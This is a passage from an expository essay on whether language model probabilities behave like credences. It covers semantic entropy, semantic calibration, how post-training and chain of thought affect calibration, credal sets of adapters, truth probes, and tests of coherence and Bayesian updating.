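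−Σₜ q(t) log p(t)

This is the expected log score of a forecaster who reports p when the true chances are q. The log score is proper, so the expected score is lowest when p(t) = q(t) for every token. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) call a model that reaches this minimum an ideal estimator. Its probabilities match the distribution that produced the text.

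That distribution describes what people write, which can differ from what is true. The Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, but many people believe it is. Suppose the question of whether it is visible appears on 1,000 web pages, with the answer "yes" on 600 and "no" on 400.

| Model | "Yes" | "No" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the pages | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| almost certain of the truth | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.77 |

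The second model is much closer to the truth, but its penalty is four times as high, and further training on these pages would move it towards the myth.

The probabilities also depend on all the text before the question. If most pages that say "no" are encyclopedia articles, a good base model will give "no" a high probability after text that looks like an encyclopedia. Users can use this by putting a few correctly answered questions before their own, which makes a correct answer the natural continuation. The probability still estimates what a certain kind of writer would say next, so it is only as reliable as those writers.

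Text can mislead even when no writer is mistaken. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is probably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow banana.

### Estimating a distribution and predicting an answer

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Wagner and Abend argue that a model should assign "heads" a different probability in each of three tasks involving this coin.

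| Job | Ideal probability of the word "heads" |
|---|---|
| continue a text about the coin | the share of such texts that say "heads" |
| guess the next toss | 1 |
| describe the coin | 0.7, stated as a number |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a person who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The best strategy is therefore to guess heads with probability 1. A model that always answers "heads" is guessing as well as possible, and its behaviour doesn't imply that it represents the coin as certain to land heads.

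A model trained only to match text can still end up always outputting "heads". If the writers watched each toss and reported it faithfully, "heads" appears in 70% of their reports. If they were instead predicting unseen tosses and knew the coin favored heads, they all sensibly wrote "heads", and an ideal estimator of their text gives it a probability of 1.

Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers should not treat the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence in that answer. In one of their examples, a user asks two models for a man's date of birth. One answers "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time. The hedge expresses how likely the date is to be right, whereas the probability of generating the date reflects only the choice of what to say. In another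 example, 80% of answers say that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that the writer is unsure. A model that reproduced those proportions would tell about one user in ten, perhaps very confidently, that the Earth is flat.

This argument is convincing for models trained to give the best answer, but it is weaker for base models, at least on questions whose answers in text are nearly always correct. Suppose the training text includes thousands of obscure trivia questions, each followed by the right answer. An ideal estimator would give every right answer a probability of 1, but a real network cannot store them all. If it can narrow a type of question down to two candidates, and the first is right 60% of the time, it minimizes its average penalty by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The people who wrote the text all knew the answers, so the spread comes from the limits of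 what the network has learned. Honest forecasters minimize their expected penalty under the log score in the same way, so the network's 0.6 looks much like a credence.

### Adding up the wordings

Even then, the 0.6 has to belong to an answer's meaning, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with these probabilities:

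| Answer | Probability | City it names |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, ACT" | 0.10 | Canberra |
| all others | 0.10 | various |

The most likely string is "Sydney", but the most likely claim is that the capital is Canberra, which has a probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. Software that searched for the most likely string would therefore return the wrong city. The first word doesn't identify the right city either, because among the four listed answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" each come first with a probability of 0.35.

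Each string's probability is a product of token probabilities. For "It is Canberra" the product might be 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.20, where each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. The probability of a claim is the sum over all the strings that express it:

P(claim | question) = Σ p(string | question), over every string that expresses the claim

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible strings is astronomically large. Researchers estimate it in three steps:

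1. Sampling. They put the same question to the model many times, usually at temperature 1, because other temperatures would change the probabilities they want to estimate. In 50 answers they might get "Sydney" 17 times, "Canberra" 13 times, "It is Canberra" 10 times, "Canberra, ACT" 5 times and something else 5 times.
2. Grouping. They put answers with the same meaning together, so the three wordings that name Canberra become one group of 28.
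3. Counting. They divide the size of each group by the number of samples, which gives Canberra 28/50, or 0.56.

The estimate varies from one set of samples to another. If the true probability is 0.55, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and about 16 with 10.

Grouping answers by meaning is hard because whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the question. "It launched on 1 October 1998" and "It launched in 1998" agree if the user wanted the year, but not if she wanted the date. A rule that always separates them will make a model look uncertain when its answers differ only in detail.

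### Semantic entropy

The best-known method built on these steps measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to catch what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). For example, a model asked twice for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein the first time and a wrong variant the second.

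Their method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built to detect entailment. It then computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of error-detection methods, also describes, the formula needs only the counts:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the samples in group k. H is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and H rises as the answers spread over more meanings. For the capital of Australia, with "all others" as one group, H is 0.93. The entropy of the exact wordings is 1.50, and the extra 0.57 comes entirely from the different ways of saying "Canberra". If a model gave only four wordings of "Canberra", all equally often, the entropy of the wordings would be 1.39 and the semantic entropy would be 0.

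Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple mathematics. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, while entropy based on exact wordings scored 0.691. Asking each model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the network's internal state scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse when trained on one kind of question and tested on another.

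They also applied the method to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then measured how far the new answers agreed with the original, which gave each claim its own measure of uncertainty. Generating the whole paragraph again would not work as well, because the new version might discuss the person's family where the first discussed her career.

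Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, so it is not a credence in any particular answer. If a model's answers divide equally between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69. If half its answers have one meaning and a tenth have each of five others, the entropy is 1.50, even though the top answer has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, these results don't show whether an answer that a model gives 70% of the time is right 70% of the time.

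### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested exactly that. They sort a model's possible answers to a question into groups with the same meaning. The share of the most common group is the model's semantic confidence, and its semantic accuracy on that question is 1 if this group contains the right answer and 0 if it does not. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence c,

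P(the most common group is right | its share is c) = c

In the Australian example, the semantic confidence is 0.55 and the semantic accuracy is 1. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right on about 55% of the questions where its confidence is 0.55.

No part of next-token training mentions meanings, so it is surprising that a base model might be calibrated in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by arguing that miscalibration would leave an easy way to reduce the training penalty. Suppose a model gives its most common answer a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions, and that this answer is right on only 60% of them. Ignoring how the remaining probability is divided, the average penalty is

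−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers that answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces the average penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty.

The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and then ask when this one is easy. The network produces one token at a time, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens. To make all three less likely, the network must adjust the probabilities of its first token according to how often each beginning leads to Paris. This is possible only if it can already predict, from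 the question alone, how often its answers will have each meaning. It does not have to predict which answer is right. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration when they work out the answer in many steps.

To test this, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, put five solved examples before each question, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. For example, the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a calibration error of only about 0.02 to 0.03 on one set of competition-style mathematics problems.

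Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. They answered far fewer questions correctly, but their wrong answers were also more scattered. Earlier studies with multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, so this result may depend on the type of question. Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why image classifiers, which use a similar training penalty, are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier as long as its mistakes keep decreasing, even after its penalty on new images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the penalty and stop before it rises.

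These results partly answer Wagner and Abend. They are right that text frequencies match the facts only when the text reports the facts faithfully, but quiz questions with their answers nearly meet that condition. For such questions, a base model's answer probabilities can be good estimates of the chance that each answer is right.

### What post-training does to answer probabilities

Most people use assistants, not base models, and post-training often breaks this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

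A closer comparison covered three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was the base model, and the second had been trained further on examples of good answers, with the usual next-token penalty. The third had gone through that same training and then direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce answers people prefer and less likely to produce those they reject. The first two were better calibrated, while the third was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory well, because the first two were trained only with a proper scoring rule, which preference training does not use. However, the evidence comes from only one family of models.

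In the abstract of the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. That wording seems too broad, because the model trained only on examples did better, and training on examples is also a form of instruction tuning.

If a model is rewarded for correct answers and its best answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, it gets the most reward by always giving that answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this change but doesn't reverse it. After enough training, the model may give the same answer 99 times in 100 and still be right only 60% of the time. It then gets more answers right than before, but its answer probabilities are much worse as credences. Developers can instead base the reward on a proper score for the model's stated confidence.

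A model can lose calibration without losing discrimination, so its probabilities may still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.790 from chat and instruction-tuned models, so the spread of such a model's answers can still show which questions it is more likely to get wrong. To get an actual probability, a user would have to check how often past answers with a given spread were right.

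### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can also make the model poorly calibrated. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first became *under*confident. The Qwen3 base model's calibration error rose to about 0.20.

Semantic accuracy scores the model's most common answer rather than a single attempt. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right result and the other 20 reach different wrong results. The model's semantic confidence is 0.6, but if it does about this well on every problem, its most common answer is always right. 0.6 is still exactly the chance that any one attempt is right, and it understates accuracy only when someone takes all 50 attempts and uses the most common result. Wagner and Abend describe the same effect with human judges. If most judges favour the right answer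 and the others' mistakes are independent noise, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as more judges join, even though the share who agree stays the same.

When post-trained models reasoned before answering, they were underconfident on easy school problems and overconfident on harder ones, where many attempts presumably shared the same mistake.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of adjustable numbers added to a network while its original numbers stay fixed. For each combination of five model sizes and three answer styles, they trained an adapter to predict how the base model's answers would divide among meanings, using the question alone. Where the adapter predicted this division well, the base model was well calibrated. The adapters did badly for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers,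 and calibration error was also high in these cases. This is only a correlation across 15 cases, but the researchers had predicted it from their theory. Measuring how well an adapter predicts the division also doesn't require knowing any right answers.

Long reasoning also makes a model's token probabilities harder to use. By the time a model writes "so the answer is", its earlier steps have usually settled what comes next, so the answer may have a probability of 0.99 even if one of those steps was a mistake. The uncertainty was in the earlier choices, spread over hundreds of tokens. Repeating the whole chain of reasoning and comparing the final answers recovers this uncertainty, but takes much more computation than a single run. Multiplying the token probabilities from one run doesn't recover it, because the product mostly reflects choices of wording that don't affect the result. For a thousand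 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004.

### What sampling misses

Agreement among samples shows that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. If it repeats the myth about the Great Wall in 48 of 50 samples, its semantic confidence is 0.96 and its semantic entropy is close to 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch errors a model has learned from its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the right answers differ from what people usually write.

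Good calibration on a large set of ordinary questions doesn't rule out such errors either, since calibration is an average. If a model has a confidence of 0.96 in each of 1,000 answers and 40 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, even if all 40 wrong answers repeat popular myths. A user who mostly asks about popular myths will find the model badly overconfident.

Generating 50 answers also takes about 50 times as much computing as generating one, not counting the work of grouping them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that estimates semantic entropy with much less computing, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that learn to predict it from the network's internal state. Even a perfect predictor of semantic entropy would miss errors that the model makes consistently, because semantic entropy itself doesn't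 detect them.

### Sets of probabilities

All of these methods describe a model's uncertainty with a single distribution. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use a set of distributions instead, much as some philosophers represent a person's imprecise credence with a set of probabilities. They train five LoRA adapters for the same network on the same task, each with different settings and a different random selection of the training data. Each adapter gives every answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of the five are the answer's lower and upper probabilities.

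The model commits to an answer if its lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this comparison does not rule out. To see what this adds, suppose that Canberra and Sydney are the only candidates, and that two groups of five adapters give Canberra these probabilities:

| | Canberra, adapter by adapter | Average | Canberra's range | Sydney's range | Output |
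|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Canberra |
| disagreement | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.075–0.95 | 0.05–0.925 | both cities |

The average is 0.6 in both cases, even though two of the adapters in the second group strongly favour Sydney. Unlike a single probability, the ranges show how much the answer depends on arbitrary details of training.

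For open-ended answers, the method follows several possible answers token by token and records the probability that each adapter gives them. It groups two answers only if all five adapters classify them as having the same meaning. Some probability always belongs to answers that the method never wrote out, and the method adds this to the upper probability of every meaning, so an incomplete search makes the model's estimates more cautious.

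The basic rule ignores the stakes, and when the adapters agree it picks the top answer. If all five gave one answer 0.3 and no other answer more than 0.2, the rule would pick the first answer because its lower probability of 0.3 is higher than any other answer's probability, even though it is probably wrong. For open-ended answers, an extra condition blocks some such cases by requiring the lower probability to be at least as large as the probability of the unwritten answers. When mistakes carry a known loss, Manchingal and colleagues offer a version that applies the usual decision threshold to the answer's lower probability, which is the lowest that any of the five adapters gives it.

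Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. Most impressively, when the researchers replaced the passage that a conversational question was about with a wrong one, the models committed to an answer on only 4–8% of questions, down from 31–48%.

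The method also beat semantic entropy at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the conversational questions, the Gemma model's AUROC was 0.844 with the lower probability and 0.709 with semantic entropy. But the semantic entropy came from the original model, without the five adapters trained on that kind of question. Averaging those adapters, a fairer comparison, scored 0.806. When each method skipped the 20% of questions it was least sure of, the credal method was right on 85.0% of the rest and the averaged adapters on 84.5%. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, the averaged adapters were slightly ahead, 92.0% to 91.5%. Most of the advantage over semantic entropy therefore seems to come from having five trained adapters, and a smaller part from keeping their probabilities separate.

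The width of a range also depends on which adapters the developers train. Adding an adapter can widen a range but never narrow it, so a range from five adapters is not comparable with one from ten. Running five adapters takes about five times as much computation as running one model. All five also share the original network, so if it learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will probably all give it a high probability, and the narrow range will make the myth look well established.

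## Whether a model's probabilities behave like credences

An almanac that gives a 30% chance of rain for every 4 March may be perfectly calibrated without having any beliefs about the weather. A language model's probabilities could likewise match how often its answers are right without being credences. Even so, researchers often describe a model as "70% confident" of something, much as they would describe a person.

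Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers attribute confidence to a language model, they generally mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong numbers.

### What researchers mean and what they measure

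When researchers say a model is "70% confident", they seem to mean more than that it gives some token a probability of 0.7, because they attribute confidence about films, medicine and arithmetic, not just about which word comes next. Keeling and Street also reject the reading that someone can simply get a useful number out of the model, whatever happens inside it. They point out that many of these researchers say they want honest models, and that some warn a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own to misreport. Keeling and Street accept that some attributions may not be literal, and an engineer who just wants to predict errors needn't care whether the model has its own confidence.

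Statements that literally attribute credences to models are false if models have none. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and ask whether such states best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using typed commands and then describe the layout. Credences about the space would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also predict from a network's internal numbers whether a sentence is true, which suggests that the network has some attitude towards claims. But that attitude could be all or nothing rather than a matter of degree, or even a kind of desire that happens to correlate with truth.

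Measuring credences from token probabilities requires a rule that connects words to claims. For example, a model asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia might assign a probability of 0.50 to "Yes" as its first token, 0.10 to "Correct", 0.20 to "No", 0.15 to "Probably" and 0.05 to irrelevant tokens.

| Rule | Credence that it is Canberra |
|---|---|
| the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.60 |
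| the same, divided by the total for "yes" and "no" words | 0.75 |

Keeling and Street reject all three. The first rule favours one affirmative word for no reason. Under the second, the probabilities of the claim and its denial add up to only 0.80. The third leaves out "Probably", which expresses a legitimate attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 15% probability of saying "Probably" with a 60% probability of saying yes. Asking for a single letter, A or B, can reduce this last problem, but rewording the question would still change the numbers.

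Sampling many answers at a temperature of 1, without discarding unlikely tokens, avoids some of these difficulties, but Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to think that the answer frequencies reflect credences. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of semantic calibration gives a partial reason by explaining why a base model's answer frequencies should match its accuracy, but it doesn't show that an inner state of confidence produces those frequencies.

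Keeling and Street distrust a model's stated confidence because the software samples it at random, so the same model might have reported a different number. This objection is weak, since a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilo still measures weight, and they accept that averaging many reports might help. A more serious problem is that models learn to talk about confidence by imitating people, who were describing their own confidence.

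### Credences as a pattern of choices

Keeling and Street set aside the choice-based view of credences because researchers usually cite answers and reports rather than choices. The computer scientist Wilder takes that view more seriously. He draws on Savage's theorem and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as roughly rational predicts its behaviour well. A model's credences would then be the probabilities that best explain its decisions, provided the decisions are coherent enough for any probabilities to explain them.

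We can test whether a probability is a model's credence. If a credence sums up everything the model has to go on, then knowing the truth should not help us predict the model's choice once we know the credence. Suppose a model appears to have a credence of 0.7 in pneumonia for each of 100 patients, of whom 70 have it. If it prescribes antibiotics to all 70 but to only 10 of the other 30, its choices use information that the 0.7 leaves out, so 0.7 was not its credence. Wilder reports that, in research led by his student Khurram Yamin, strong models come close to meeting such conditions. The tasks were simple, with a single unknown fact and a short list of possible actions.

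Any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and preferences, however bizarre, so the view needs a standard of rationality to rule out most of these sets. It is also unclear whether to attribute beliefs to the model or to each character it plays, and Wilder leaves the question open. A developer can instruct the same model to act as a nervous intern or as a veteran consultant, and the two characters may act on different probabilities.

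### Reading truth from a model's activations

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Nobody can pay a model for a good Brier score, and it is unclear whether models have preferences. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and propose four conditions that it should meet to a reasonable degree:

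- Accuracy. It is mostly right about settled facts that the model had every chance to learn. If it comes in degrees, a proper scoring rule should give it a good score.
- Coherence. It roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, works for combined claims and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity. The same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and plants.
- Use. The model relies on it to produce its output.

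The usual tool for finding such a representation is a probe. As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers give the network many sentences that they have labelled true or false, and save the activations for the last token at one layer. They then train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the label from the activations without seeing the sentence. The simplest kind computes

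p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes this way in 2023, and the probes classified new sentences well. But the sentences were all affirmative, such as "Paris is the capital of France" or "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added denials such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other denials. The probes' output on the denials was therefore close to unrelated to truth, whereas a probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored below 20% on them.

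Another kind of probe needs no labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on pairs of opposite sentences, with a penalty of

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

where p and q are the probe's outputs for the two. The first term rewards coherence, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. However, a probe that gave 1 to whatever most Westerners believe and 0 to its denial would have no penalty at all, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. Nor can the outputs be degrees of confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, so training drives the probe to extremes whatever the network's own confidence may be.

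Labels do not remove the difficulty, because researchers can only label well-settled claims, and nearly all the true ones are also easy to check online. It is also doubtful that models represent truth uniformly across different kinds of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

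Even a perfect probe could find information that the network never treats as true or false. A probe trained on scans of a doctor's visual cortex as she looks at X-rays might learn to detect pneumonia even when she has formed no opinion about the diagnosis. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore added the condition that the network must use the information, which researchers test by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

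### How confidence can be calibrated and incoherent

Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. We cannot count the stars in the Milky Way, but a model's probabilities that the number is even and that it is odd should still add up to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore treats coherence checks as a complement to calibration, which requires known outcomes.

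Calibration does not guarantee coherence, because it compares averages over many claims and ignores how the claims are related. Suppose a model gives probabilities to 200 claims and their denials, and that 70% of the claims are true:

| | Probability of claim | Claims true | Probability of denial | Denials true | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 100 pairs | 0.7 | 70 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.2 |
| second 100 pairs | 0.5 | 70 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.8 |

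The model is perfectly calibrated. Of the statements it puts at 0.7, 70% are true, and of those at 0.3, 30% are true. Of the 200 statements at 0.5, 100 are true (70 claims and 30 denials). But every pair breaks the laws of probability, because the probabilities of the claim and its denial don't sum to 1.

### Tests of coherence

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models' stated confidence. They had GPT-4o write uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handers, and kept 517 of them. GPT-4o also wrote a denial, a narrower version and a broader version of each claim, which Freedman and Toni checked by hand. They then asked seven models how likely the statements were and averaged five replies to each.

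GPT-4o did better than most, but its probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 59 of 100 cases. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 missed that range for 94% of 400 claims. GPT-4o gave the narrower version of a claim a lower probability than the original 66% of the time and the broader version a higher one 74% of the time. Those two figures understate how well it followed the laws of probability, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures and the laws allow them. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

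A pair of probabilities can also be slightly or badly incoherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses a known result that, for stakes of a fixed total size, the profit a Dutch book can guarantee equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured as the largest change any one probability needs. If a model gives a claim 0.6 and its denial 0.5, lowering each by 0.05 makes them coherent, so a bookmaker whose stakes total $100 can guarantee a profit of only $5. Many of GPT-4o's failures may have been about this size.

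In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured coherence in more ways, using a set of tests called CoherenceBench. Their main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers. They compared three measures of its confidence: the confidence it stated, the probability it gave to "True" when checking an answer, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

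The stated confidences did not add up as probabilities should. For 1,500 difficult factual questions, Matta and colleagues asked about each sampled answer separately and added up the confidence in different answers to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 1, but it differed from 1 by about 5 on average. A gap of that size can arise if a model gives six different answers nearly 100% each. This problem cannot occur when confidence is measured by the share of samples that give each answer, because those shares always add up to 1.

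Matta and colleagues' best-known result comes from two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. An easier version supplies the director's name. They reasoned that anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so confidence should never be lower on it. When they measured confidence by agreement among samples, it was lower on the easier version for 31% of the questions. Stated confidence and the probability of "True" were lower on the easier version only 4.9% of the time, but mostly because they were close to 1 on nearly everything.

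Some of the 31% probably reflects mistaken beliefs rather than incoherence. Suppose an obscure director made the film, but the model is nearly certain that Spielberg did, and it gives Spielberg's birthplace correctly. It can coherently give 0.95 to its answer when asked where the film's director was born, and only 0.3 to any birthplace when asked about the obscure director by name, because naming the director makes the question easier only for a model that already identifies the director correctly.

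Sampling creates further violations. If a model's true probability were 0.8 on both versions of a question, two sets of 16 samples would show lower confidence on the easier version about 41% of the time by chance, with an average drop of about 14 points in those cases. Matta and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the violations because inconsistency grew when they drew more samples, but they checked this on reworded questions, not easier ones. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which can reverse a correct order of confidence between two questions. For one-token answers, this setting squares the probabilities and rescales them. A top answer at 0.4 with six rivals at 0.1 each rises to 0.73, while an even split between two answers stays at 0.5.

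Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation may come from the measurement instead of the model's credences, but in either case it is unsafe to treat the numbers as coherent probabilities. Confidence estimated from samples also changed by an average of 0.16 between two phrasings of the same fact, though part of that change could be noise. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared common methods of estimating confidence and found that those with good calibration or discrimination often gave different estimates when the prompt was reworded, or failed to give different estimates when the answer changed.

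Calibration and coherence can improve together, so Matta and colleagues go too far in concluding that they are unrelated. In their own experiments, asking a small Llama model to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and also made its probabilities for two-step questions more consistent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a law of probability to improve calibration. The method asks a model for its confidence in its own answer and in several rivals, then divides the first figure by the total. If the model gives its own answer 0.9 and two rivals 0.8 and 0.7, its corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.4, or about 0.38. But improving either calibration or coherence does not automatically improve the other. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues report that penalising a model for exploitable probabilities made it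 more coherent than training it on the Brier score did.

### Tests of updating

Coherent credences should also change in the right way when evidence comes in. Herrmann and Levinstein left this out of their conditions, partly because the tools for measuring it were immature. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, proposed a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It compares how far a model's odds between two claims A and B should move with how far they do move:

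expected update = log [ P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B) ]
observed update = log [ P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) ] − log [ P(A) / P(B) ]

All these probabilities come from the model. In one example, A is that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, B is that it is Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers social observers. The researchers measure how likely the model is to continue with each author's name, with and without the evidence before it. In a separate run, they measure how likely the model is to produce the evidence after each name. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such cases in ten categories.

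For the base models in the main comparison, the score ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest model tested, a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters. It rose steadily with size (r = 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). Even the best models' probabilities moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

A correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the updates, so a model whose updates were always exactly half as large as they should be would score a perfect 1. Every model updated too little. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the observed updates were on average about 0.46 times the expected ones. If the evidence was eight times as likely with Austen as with Shakespeare, this model's odds for Austen would typically rise by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 8.

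Underreaction could mean that the models treat evidence as weaker than it is, but the test may also be partly responsible. It compares text where the evidence comes first with text where the author's name comes first, and people may write these two kinds of text differently. If so, even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test. Imran and colleagues also doubt whether token probabilities reflect the beliefs a model would act on.

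Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested assistants instead, placing various passages before a question and asking for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

| Passage before the question | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.93 | 73% |
| correct and relevant | 0.99 | 92% |
| correct, with contradictory sentences added | 0.98 | 91% |
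| contradicts the correct passage | 0.88 | 68% |
| about another question | 0.86 | 70% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Contradictory sentences had little effect when the correct ones were also present. The clearest failure was with irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect but lowered confidence more than the misleading ones did. Passages from a completely different set of questions had a smaller effect, so the model may partly have been treating nearly relevant passages as clues. A person given a page on volcanoes before a question about earthquakes might also suspect that she had missed something.

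These averages do not show how confidence in any one claim changed, because the model could give a different answer each time. If a misleading passage makes it switch from "oxygen" at 0.9 to "nitrogen" at 0.9, its average confidence stays the same, although its credence in oxygen must have fallen sharply. Testing Bayes' rule requires following the same claims throughout, as Imran and colleagues did. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends their coefficient to games in which a model must infer something hidden from an opponent's moves. It applies the coefficient both to the probabilities the model states and to those a linear probe reads from its activations. The opponent is another language model, and its move probabilities determine how strong each piece of evidence is, so the test does not depend on how people order their sentences.

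### Whether incoherence rules out credences

People are incoherent too, so incoherence alone cannot show that models have no credences. The journalist who was surer that an album would be incredible than that it would come out still had some degree of confidence in both. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point, citing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on errors of judgment, and say that people are coherent *enough* for the notion of belief to be useful.

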